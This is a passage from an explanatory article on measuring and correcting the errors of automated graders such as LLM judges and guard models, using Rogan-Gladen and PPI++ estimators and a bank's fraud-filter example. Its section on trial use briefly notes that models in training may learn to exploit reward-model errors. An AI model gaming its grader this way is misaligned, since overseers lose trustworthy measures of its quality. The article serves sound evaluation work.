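where n is the number of answers that only the grader has labelled, and people have labelled m₁ correct answers and m₀ incorrect ones. Grading more answers by machine shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only with more human labels.

In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% interval contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except when the true rate was near the value at which the grader's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out.

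With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. If a grader passes 15% of answers and its estimated false pass rate is 20%, the formula gives a negative share of correct answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case in which the specificity for one film dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

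Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed number of labels between correct and incorrect answers. Their approximate rule is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac1p-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

If the grader in the example passes 83% of a model's answers, the rule assigns about 155 of 200 labels to correct answers and 45 to incorrect ones. When most answers are correct, the grader's mistakes on correct answers affect the total most, so they are worth measuring more precisely. With a very large number of graded answers, this split makes the interval about 18% shorter than an even split. The team starts by labelling about ten answers of each kind to estimate the two error rates.

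To follow the rule, a team needs a way to find correct and incorrect answers that doesn't depend on the grader's verdicts, such as using questions with known solutions. If the team labelled mostly answers that the grader had passed, it would overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity.

All this assumes that the grader's errors depend only on the true label. Sensitivity and specificity must be the same for the labelled answers and the new ones, but the share of correct answers can differ. In one simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the share at 50% in the new data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed accurate on average.

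They justify the condition by noting that teams normally use the same judge and instructions for both sets. That keeps the grader the same, but it doesn't make a new model's mistakes as easy to spot as the old model's. They acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could break the condition, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. In the example above, this would work if the team could sort mistakes into blatant and subtle ones, but that is roughly what the grader is bad at.

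The correction also adds noise, which can outweigh the bias it removes. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used 10% of the votes for the correction and repeated the test with 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave exactly the right order, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in 46%. The correction helped GPT-4.1 only when it used 40% of the votes.

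### Prediction-powered inference

A team that can label some of the new model's own answers has a better option, called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe the version that most recent work uses. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust for luck in which answers people happened to label:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}}-p_{\text{labelled}})$$

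Here ȳ is the share of labelled answers that people passed. The two pass rates are the shares of the remaining answers and of the labelled answers that the grader passed.

Suppose people label 200 of the new model's answers and pass 57% of them. The grader passes 60% of the same answers and 62% of the rest. The labelled sample therefore probably contains slightly fewer good answers than the rest, so the estimate should go up a little. With λ = 0.7, it becomes 57 + 0.7 × (62 − 60) = 58.4%.

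The weight λ controls how much the grader's labels affect the result. The original PPI method fixes it at 1, and setting it to 0 means ignoring the grader. PPI++ estimates the value that gives the most precise result, which is about 0.7 for the grader in the example and close to 0 for a very poor one. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method's intervals remain valid even if the grader is bad, because the method never treats the grader's labels as the truth.

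The next table gives each method's 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the example grader with q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.8, θ = 0.6 and human labels for a random 200 of the model's own answers. The margins come from the standard large-sample formulas.

| Method | 1,000 more answers graded | Unlimited answers graded |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| PPI++ | 5.2 | 4.8 |

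Rogan–Gladen does no better here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to do better, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

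Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with an imperfect grader and large random samples from the same data, even the original PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen. For yes-or-no labels, they prove that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. They also tested the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using only 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

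But a simple average of those 41 to 49 votes would have an interval roughly 25 points wide, so the judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added no precision. PPI++ limits the harm a poor grader can do to an estimate, but it can't get much information from that grader.

### Why teams share labels anyway

Rogan–Gladen remains attractive because sensitivity and specificity seem to depend only on the grader. If they did, a team could estimate both rates from one labelled set of answers and use them for every later model. PPI++ needs new labels for each model. It starts from the share of correct answers in the labelled sample, and Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution.

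*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines using PPI++ to estimate a new model's true rate from human labels on an old model's outputs. The estimate starts from ȳ, the old model's true rate, and the formula has to convert the difference between the two models' pass rates into a difference in true rates. If the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models, the difference in pass rates is J times the difference in true rates, so λ has to be 1/J. With that value, PPI++ becomes exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

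For the example grader, λ is about 0.7 with the new model's own labels and 1.4 with borrowed ones. For a bad grader, with a J of 0.1, λ is about 0.1 with the model's own labels, so the grader's results count for very little, but about 10 with borrowed labels, so they count for a great deal.

### Errors grow as 1/J

Fiedler also derives the error that results from borrowing the wrong rates. If Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the new model's sensitivity and specificity minus the old model's, the corrected rate is off by

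$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

In the earlier example, specificity fell by 0.2, so the error is 0.4 × 0.2/0.7, or 11 points. The numerator is the change in pass rate due to the grader's different behaviour, which is 8 points. The same 8 points would produce an error of 27 points if J were 0.3, and 80 points if J were 0.1.

Fiedler therefore recommends that teams estimate J separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before they trust a corrected result. If J is low, the correction will be unstable. If J clearly differs between two models, the same error rates shouldn't be used for both. Sharing error rates may still be wrong when the interval for the difference includes zero, because a wide interval can also include large differences.

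Another reason not to rely on the difference in J is that opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity cancel in J but add up in the error. Suppose the grader is more lenient towards the new model, so that sensitivity rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.7. J is still 0.7, but the error formula gives 0.10/0.7, or 14 points. A more polished model could easily cause this pattern, so teams should compare the two rates separately and put them into the error formula. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both rates, which makes this possible.

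### Gemma and Qwen on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, so the test needed no human labelling.

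A third of the questions served as the labelled set. For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the grader's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models, as if Qwen were the old model and Gemma 3 the new one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models. Rogan–Gladen with the grader's error rates estimated separately for each model used twice as many labels.

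The table gives J for each model and the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen, in percentage points. The true difference is in brackets after the subject.

| Subject and judge | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Own Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (+0.3), Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics (+0.3), Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
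| Biology (+4.8), Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology (+4.8), Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Law (+2.6), Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Law (+2.6), Gemma 4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 | +1.0 |
| Engineering (+1.2), Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |
| Engineering (+1.2), Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +5.5 |

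In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the shared correction put Gemma 3 33 points behind. The 95% interval for that deficit was 19 to 49 points, so the incorrect result looked very certain. Mistral Large had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

A shared correction can't reverse a raw comparison that points the wrong way. When two models share error rates, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by J. Dividing by a J between 0 and 1 makes the difference larger but doesn't change its sign. In biology, the correction turns the wrong difference of −12.7 into −12.7/0.38, or about −33.

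The difference in J between the models was a clear warning sign in biology, where its intervals excluded zero with both judges, but not in mathematics or in engineering with Mistral Large. In mathematics, the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind when the two models were practically tied. In engineering with Mistral Large, the shared correction was about 20 points off. Specificity there was clearly lower for Gemma 3 (0.64) than for Qwen (0.80), but Gemma 3's slightly higher sensitivity partly offset this difference in J.

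A grader's raw scores can also give the right difference between two models by luck. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. Both estimates were almost 40 points too high, but the difference between them was right because the errors were about equal.

PPI++ was the most reliable method overall, but in biology it put Gemma 3 too far ahead, and most of its intervals missed the true difference. Fiedler attributes this to the judges' poor quality, but that can't be the full explanation, because PPI++ relies mainly on the labels when the judge is poor. All the PPI++ estimates for biology used the same labelled third of the questions, so one unlucky split could have pushed them all up.

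### Old error rates and new coding agents

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured LLM judges' errors on one version of an agent and reused those measurements for the next version, which is the kind of sharing software teams are most likely to try. The main experiment covered 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents on 250 real software issues. Three judges read each proposed code change, and the software's own tests supplied the true labels.

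The raw difference between two versions was wrong by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. On a set of web agents that experts had labelled, the same method raised the error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

The damage was much greater for coding because the judges were poor at grading code. They typically passed between 40% and 66% of failed code changes, depending on the judge, which gives a J of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. They were also more likely to pass an agent's failures if the agent was good at the task. If an update improves an agent, the specificity measured before the update therefore tends to be too high.

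Two errors that partly offset each other also helped the raw comparisons. The judges were more lenient towards the newer versions, which inflated the improvements, but their ordinary mistakes made every difference look smaller. The correction removed this shrinkage and magnified the effect of the leniency.

Li recommends labelling the same tasks for both versions and applying PPI++ to the differences. In simulated audits of the web agents, 95% intervals from 40 or more labelled tasks contained the true difference 93% to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge alone contained it in 77% of comparisons.

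However, the judge contributed little to this. With 80 labelled tasks, it narrowed the intervals by 13% for web agents and 5% for coding agents, as much as labelling about 25 and 9 more tasks would. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the few tasks where their results differ help determine which is better. For web agents, the judges were less accurate on those tasks, with a J of 0.55 compared with 0.67 on the others.

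### When error rates can be shared

The right approach depends on what has changed since people labelled the responses:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Only the share of correct or harmful responses | Keep the error rates and use Rogan–Gladen |
| The grader, its instructions or its threshold | Run the new grader on the responses people have already labelled |
| The graded model, language or subject | Label a random sample of the new responses and use PPI++ |
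| The content policy | Label again under the new policy, including any old responses still in use |

The first row is the strongest case for sharing. A company might monitor one version of a chatbot every month, with similar users and the same guard model. If violations become more common but remain the same kinds of violations, sensitivity and specificity should stay the same. PPI++ with January's labels would then give a biased estimate for June, but Rogan–Gladen wouldn't.

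It takes a lot of labels to check whether the grader's error rates on a new model's answers are close enough to the old ones to add the model to the first row. With 50 incorrect answers from each model and a specificity of about 0.8, the margin of error on the difference in specificity is 16 points. For the example grader, an undetected change of that size would make the corrected rate wrong by 9 points. If 40% of the new model's answers are incorrect, finding 50 of them means labelling about 125 answers. With PPI++, the same 125 labels would give the model's true rate to within about 6 points, without borrowed error rates.

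Sharing error rates across models can therefore save labels only if the labels used for the check serve many models. Fiedler suggests that a team can reuse error rates in later evaluations once they prove stable for a particular judge and set of models. This seems reasonable if J is high, the later evaluations use the same models on similar tasks, and the decision doesn't depend on a few points. Given Li's results, the suggestion doesn't extend to a new generation of models.

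Researchers do apply error rates measured on one group to another without such a check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968. None of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the study applied the rates to such pairs too, calling this "a plausible but untested assumption". The risk is modest because J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.84. If specificity were really 0.95 for human pairs, the corrected share of similar pairs would be about 2 percentage points too high, which would matter only if similar pairs were rare.

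For rankings, *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) proposes combining older human comparisons with an LLM judge's comparisons of the new model. It proves that the precision of this method is limited, because adding more of the judge's comparisons can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the older human ones.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

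All these methods estimate the share of responses that the labellers would pass. Lee and colleagues say that they treat human judgment as the truth. If labellers pass medical answers because they are clear and confident, PPI++ will precisely estimate the share of answers that are clear and confident. More labels will narrow the confidence interval without moving it closer to the share that is medically correct.

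The labelling process can also hide the grader's mistakes. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that displayed the grader's verdict, and acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it. The grader's sensitivity and specificity then look better than they are, so the correction is too small. Labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict before they give their own.

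Even an answer key can be the wrong standard for measuring a judge's errors. Fiedler told the judges to pass reasoning only if it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, but the true labels depended only on the final letter. In biology, both judges rejected 25.4% of Gemma 3's correct answers. This close agreement suggests that the cause lay in the answers, perhaps because Gemma 3 often picked the right letter without explaining enough. If so, the judges were correctly following their instructions in many of their supposed errors, and J was low partly because the judges and the labels measured different qualities.

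## Testing a grader before reuse

A team can find many of these problems before it relies on a grader. The procedure has nine steps:

1. Write down what the score should measure and what decision it will drive.
2. Compare this with the grader's documentation.
3. Fix the grader's version.
4. Sample cases from the new setting.
5. Have people label them without seeing the scores.
6. Set the threshold.
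7. Run a small trial of the actual use.
8. Keep the grader, change its threshold, retrain it or replace it.
9. Keep checking.

Suppose a bank wants to stop its customer chatbot from sending replies that would help someone commit fraud, and it has found a general-purpose guard model that is free to download.

### Before collecting labels

The best official guidance on the first step is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure, including what the definition excludes. The bank might write: "The reply gives practical help with tricking someone out of money. Explaining a scam so customers can recognise it doesn't count." The bank has decided to block every flagged reply and show the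 customer an apology.

The bank should also set its limits now, because people can easily accept a mediocre result once they have seen it. It might require the guard model to catch at least 80% of harmful replies and block at most 2% of harmless ones. *Measure*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, recommends setting acceptable limits and planning what to do if a system exceeds them.

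Some teams will find at this point that they don't need a grader, because people can estimate a model's pass rate to within about 5 percentage points by labeling 400 of its answers, chosen at random. The bank does need one, because it has to decide on every reply.

The next step is to read the documentation. Many developers publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The bank should look for the labelling instructions as well as the definition of harm, because the two may differ, as they did for Perspective. It should also check which languages and kinds of text the guard model can read, and the maximum length. Documentation can leave out important faults, so the bank still needs to test the model even if the model card is good.

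Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, which also make a useful checklist for other graders:

| Requirement | What it asks for | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed version that people can cite | Any grader |
| Validity | A stated construct, with the conditions under which it holds | Any grader |
| Contextuality | The speaker, the target and earlier messages as input | Abusive language |
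| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree | Disputed constructs |
| Multilinguality | Separate test results for each language | Any grader |
| Independence | Open-source code and no ties to a vendor or to the system being graded | Any grader |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling rules | Any grader |
| Legitimacy | A definition that affected communities help to write, with their disagreements on record | Disputed constructs |
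| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, with published findings and fixes | Any grader |
| Sustainability | Funding that survives the loss of any one funder | Any grader |

The last column follows Hartmann and colleagues, but their definition of contextuality seems too narrow. A guard model that checks an agent's purchases also needs the agent's earlier steps as input, even though nobody is being abusive.

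They conclude that no available classifier meets the first two requirements together. This is a serious problem for a research field that needs a shared standard, but a smaller one for the bank. They object that people rarely track versions of the policy prompt when they use guard models that accept a written policy. The bank can store the model file and the exact prompt, and write and test its own definition. Sustainability also matters less for a file the bank already has than for a benchmark that should last ten years.

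The record of the grader's version should also include the provider and its settings. The International Network warns that the same model may behave differently on two providers, because they can serve it with different context lengths or levels of compression.

NIST also recommends monitoring components from other contexts and assessing how far each measurement generalises beyond its original setting. It is revising the framework and has released further drafts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced one of these drafts in January 2026, and the International Network built on that draft. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another, which helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on standard tests.

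### Sampling a rare harm

Random sampling is simple, but it is expensive when harm is rare. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a formula from medical testing for the number of random cases a tester needs:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\;S(1-S)}{L^2\,\pi}$$

To estimate a grader's sensitivity to within 0.05 when it is expected to be near 0.9, a tester needs about 140 cases that are actually positive. If 1% of cases are positive, the tester has to label about 14,000 random cases to find that many. At a minute each, the labelling takes more than 230 hours.

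A sample can also be large enough overall but too small for a particular harm. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* evaluated a test for several infections at once. The sample-size formula gave 1,383 participants for an average prevalence of 10%, but that group could still have included too few positive cases of the rarer infections. The researchers therefore planned to add stored and artificial specimens for those infections.

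The bank can do the same with old fraud cases or examples that its staff write. It should report those results separately, since artificial examples can be misleading, as they were in Anthropic's filtering experiment.

A cheaper approach is to label flagged and unflagged replies at different rates. Suppose the guard model flags 2,000 of 100,000 recent replies. The bank's staff label a random 200 of the flagged replies and a random 400 of the others:

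| | Replies | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 80 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 400 | 2 | 490 |

The guard model's estimated sensitivity to harmful replies is 800/(800 + 490), or 62%. Pooling the labels without weighting them would wrongly give 80/82, or 98%, because each flagged label represents 10 replies and each unflagged label represents 245.

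The 62% estimate is still very uncertain. With 2 harmful replies among 400 unflagged ones, the 95% interval for the share that are harmful is about 0.06% to 1.8%. The guard model might therefore have missed between 59 and 1,760 harmful replies, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 31% to 93%. The uncertainty in the 80 of 200 would by itself give a range of only 58% to 66%, so most further labels should go to unflagged replies.

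They should go especially to replies that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 8,000 of the unflagged replies are in that band and 5% of them are harmful, while only 0.1% of the other 90,000 are. For the most precise total, the number of labels in each band should be proportional to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where N is the number of replies in the band and p is the share that are harmful. This comes to 1,744 for the band near the threshold and 2,845 for the rest. Out of 2,000 further labels, about 760 should go to the 8,000 replies near the threshold and 1,240 to the other 90,000. Random sampling would need about 4,500 labels to estimate the number of missed replies as precisely.

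The bank can't skip the low-scoring replies, because a grader in a new setting may give a harmful reply a very low score. Even if all 1,240 replies labeled in that band were labeled harmless, the band could still contain about 220 harmful replies.

In practice, the bank doesn't know the shares in advance. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend sorting the unflagged texts by score into bins of equal size and labelling a few texts from each. These first labels show roughly where the remaining labels will help most. Wei, Zufall and Jia add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each bin's results, so that a bin with no harmful texts among its first few labels still gets more labels.

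They tested this on 1.7 million news comments with a simple keyword filter. The best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, although using too many bins wasted labels in the first round. Their bins came from a separate language model fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments. Using a separate model is also a good idea when testing a grader for reuse, because the grader's own scores are in doubt. Bad scores from the separate model make the method less efficient but don't bias the result, because people still provide the labels.

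The same test shows why plain accuracy is a bad measure for rare harms. The keyword filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have classified 94% correctly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean sensitivity (the share of harmful content caught) and the share of flags that are correct.

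### Getting the labels right

Besides hiding the scores, the bank should shuffle flagged and unflagged replies together so labellers can't guess the grader's verdict from the batch. The labellers also need enough expertise to recognise the harm. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that existing LLM judges often disagree with experts in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. Labels from non-experts might hide that disagreement.

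Small labelling errors matter a lot when harm is rare. If labellers mistakenly call 0.5% of harmless replies harmful, they will produce about two false positives in 400 unflagged replies, which is as many harmful replies as the bank found. A second person should read every unflagged reply that the first person called harmful. They should also read some that the first person called harmless, to catch any missed harm and so that they don't know what the first person decided about each reply.

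If the two readers often disagree, the definition may be too vague. The bank should then rewrite it and relabel the affected replies before attributing the errors to the guard model.

### Setting the threshold

With a calibrated score, the best threshold depends only on the relative cost of the two errors. If a missed harmful reply costs C_miss and a wrongly blocked reply costs C_block, the bank should block a reply when the probability of harm is above

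$$\frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 19 times as costly as a wrongly blocked reply, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Graders' scores are often badly calibrated after reuse, so it is safer to count the errors at several thresholds, using the labels. In the example, the bank could keep the current threshold or lower it to include the 8,000 replies just below:

| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
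|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 800 of 1,290 (62%) | 1,200 of 1,290 (93%) |
| Harmless replies blocked | 1,200 (1.2%) | 8,800 (8.9%) |

Neither option meets both of the bank's limits. To reach 80% sensitivity, the guard model would have to catch 232 more harmful replies while blocking at most about 770 more harmless ones. The whole band contains 19 harmless replies for every harmful one, so a threshold in between would work only if most of the harmful ones scored very close to the current threshold.

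The bank should choose the threshold with one part of the labels and measure the errors with another. If it uses the same labels for both, the measured errors will tend to be too low, because the threshold will partly fit those particular replies. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and the rest for the final test. The bank has only one number to adjust, so it can reserve a larger share for the test, where it needs enough harmful replies to measure sensitivity.

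### A small trial of the actual use

Labels show how often a grader is right about existing text, but not always what will happen when people act on its scores. Liu and colleagues conclude, for example, that process reward models are often good at choosing among solutions, but that models in training may learn to exploit their errors. The trial should therefore resemble the planned use:

| Reuse | Trial | Warning sign |
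|---|---|---|
| Reward model for training | Train a model briefly and have people or a separate judge grade its answers | The reward rises but the other grades don't |
| Reward model for choosing answers | Compare its top choice with a random answer to the same prompt | The top choice is no better |
| Probe | Test it on kinds of threat that played no part in training it or setting its threshold | It catches few of them at the chosen threshold |
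| LLM judge | Grade the same content in two styles | Verdicts change more than they do between reruns |
| Guard model | Score live traffic without blocking anything | Errors exceed the limits |
| Data filter | Train small models on filtered and unfiltered text | The unwanted knowledge remains, or useful knowledge disappears |

A training trial can be too short to reveal a problem. In the two rubric experiments described earlier, the first 100 steps would have shown only improvement. A team should run the trial for about as long as it plans to train, perhaps with a smaller model. Alternatively, it can keep grading during the real run and stop if quality falls. Measuring reward variance beforehand may make the trial unnecessary.

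To test a probe, the team should hold out a whole kind of threat from training rather than a random selection of examples. If a fraud probe was trained on fake invoices and investment scams, the team could test it on identity theft. A random selection would mostly contain more fake invoices and investment scams, and the probe could do well on those by detecting words such as "payment". The test also needs harmless text about identity theft, such as advice on avoiding it.

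The team can test a judge on pairs of answers that differ only in style, as in *Know Thy Judge*. Suppose the judge gives the two answers different verdicts in 14 of 100 pairs, and in 12 of those it passes the more formal answer and fails the casual one. If style had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The judge evidently favours formal answers, which matters if the team compares a formal model with a casual one. If the 14 pairs had split evenly, the judge would be inconsistent but not biased towards either style.

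A guard model also needs testing against deliberate attacks if people have a reason to get past it, because past traffic contains few of the tricks that users will try once the bank starts blocking replies. The International Network's guidance doesn't cover this kind of testing, so a team that follows it still has to arrange for people to attack the system. The team should keep the attackers' success rate separate from the model's sensitivity on ordinary traffic, because the success rate depends on how hard the attackers tried.

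### Deciding what to do

The right decision depends on the type of error as well as the number of errors:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both error rates are within the limits, even allowing for the margins of error | Keep the grader |
| The grader ranks cases well but flags too many or too few | Change the threshold |
| It does badly on one language, topic or format | Retrain it with labels from that group, and have people review the group until then |
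| It ranks cases little better than chance | Replace it |
| It consistently applies a different definition | Replace it, or use a grader that can follow written rules |
| Training raises its score but not the quality of the answers | Don't train with it, though it may still be useful for choosing among a few answers |
| The provider can change it without notice | Replace it if results must be comparable over time |

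If the margin of error includes the limit, the team doesn't know whether the grader has passed. The bank's first estimate of 62% is inconclusive because its range, 31% to 93%, includes the 80% limit. The bank should label more replies or, if it can't, treat the result as a fail. A good average isn't enough if the errors mostly affect one group of customers, such as people who write in a second language, so the bank should also check each large group separately.

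The bank's guard model ranks replies fairly well, but changing the threshold alone is unlikely to meet both limits. The bank could block the replies above the current threshold and have a slower grader or a person read the 8,000 just below it. If the second check made no mistakes, the system would catch 93% of the harmful replies and still block only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar combination of cheap and expensive graders when there is a lot to check.

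Reviewing about 8,000 of every 100,000 replies by hand, at a minute each, would take about 133 hours. Retraining the guard model might take 5,000 new labels, or 83 hours at the same rate, plus a new test. If retraining removed the need for human review, it would take less labour than review after roughly 62,500 replies, not counting the test. A bank with a busy chatbot should probably retrain, while one that plans to replace its chatbot next month should use human review.

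Retraining makes less sense when the grader's definition differs from the bank's, because the bank would have to relabel or discard the old examples that conflict with its definition. Replacing the grader also takes work, because the bank has to repeat the test with the new one. It can reuse its human labels if its definition hasn't changed, but it has to score the replies again and may need more labels near the new grader's threshold.

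### Checking after launch

The bank should repeat the relevant steps whenever it changes the chatbot, the guard model, the content policy or the languages it supports. Besides rescoring fixed texts on a schedule, it needs to label new examples regularly to detect changes in the replies or in customers' requests.

A small random sample is poor at detecting a change in the error rate when errors are rare. If 0.5% of unflagged replies are harmful and the bank labels 100 unflagged replies a month, it will find no harmful ones in about 61% of months. If the share doubles to 1%, it will still find none in 37% of months, so it could easily miss the change.

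Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, propose drawing more of the cases that a classifier is likely to get wrong. They divide the cases into groups and estimate the error rate as

$$\hat\epsilon=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z_{jk}\,\frac{p_{jk}}{q_{jk}}$$

where w is a group's share of all cases and n is the number of labels in it. For each labelled case, z is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, p is the chance of drawing that case in a random sample from the group, and q is its actual chance. An error that was five times as likely to be drawn therefore counts one-fifth as much.

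On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, weighted sampling with 100 labels gave an estimate whose average squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On credit default data, with 500 labels, the improvement was only a factor of 1.4. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) also describes stratified sampling, which divides cases into groups without these weights, as less effective than weighted sampling.

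Weighted sampling is risky for reused graders because they may make confident mistakes in a new setting. If a confident mistake has a tenth of the usual chance of being drawn, the sample will rarely include it, and the estimate will jump when it does. The bank should therefore give every reply a reasonable chance of selection, for example by drawing half of each month's sample uniformly at random. It can also combine results over several months to detect slow changes, as long as it hasn't changed the chatbot or the guard model in that time.
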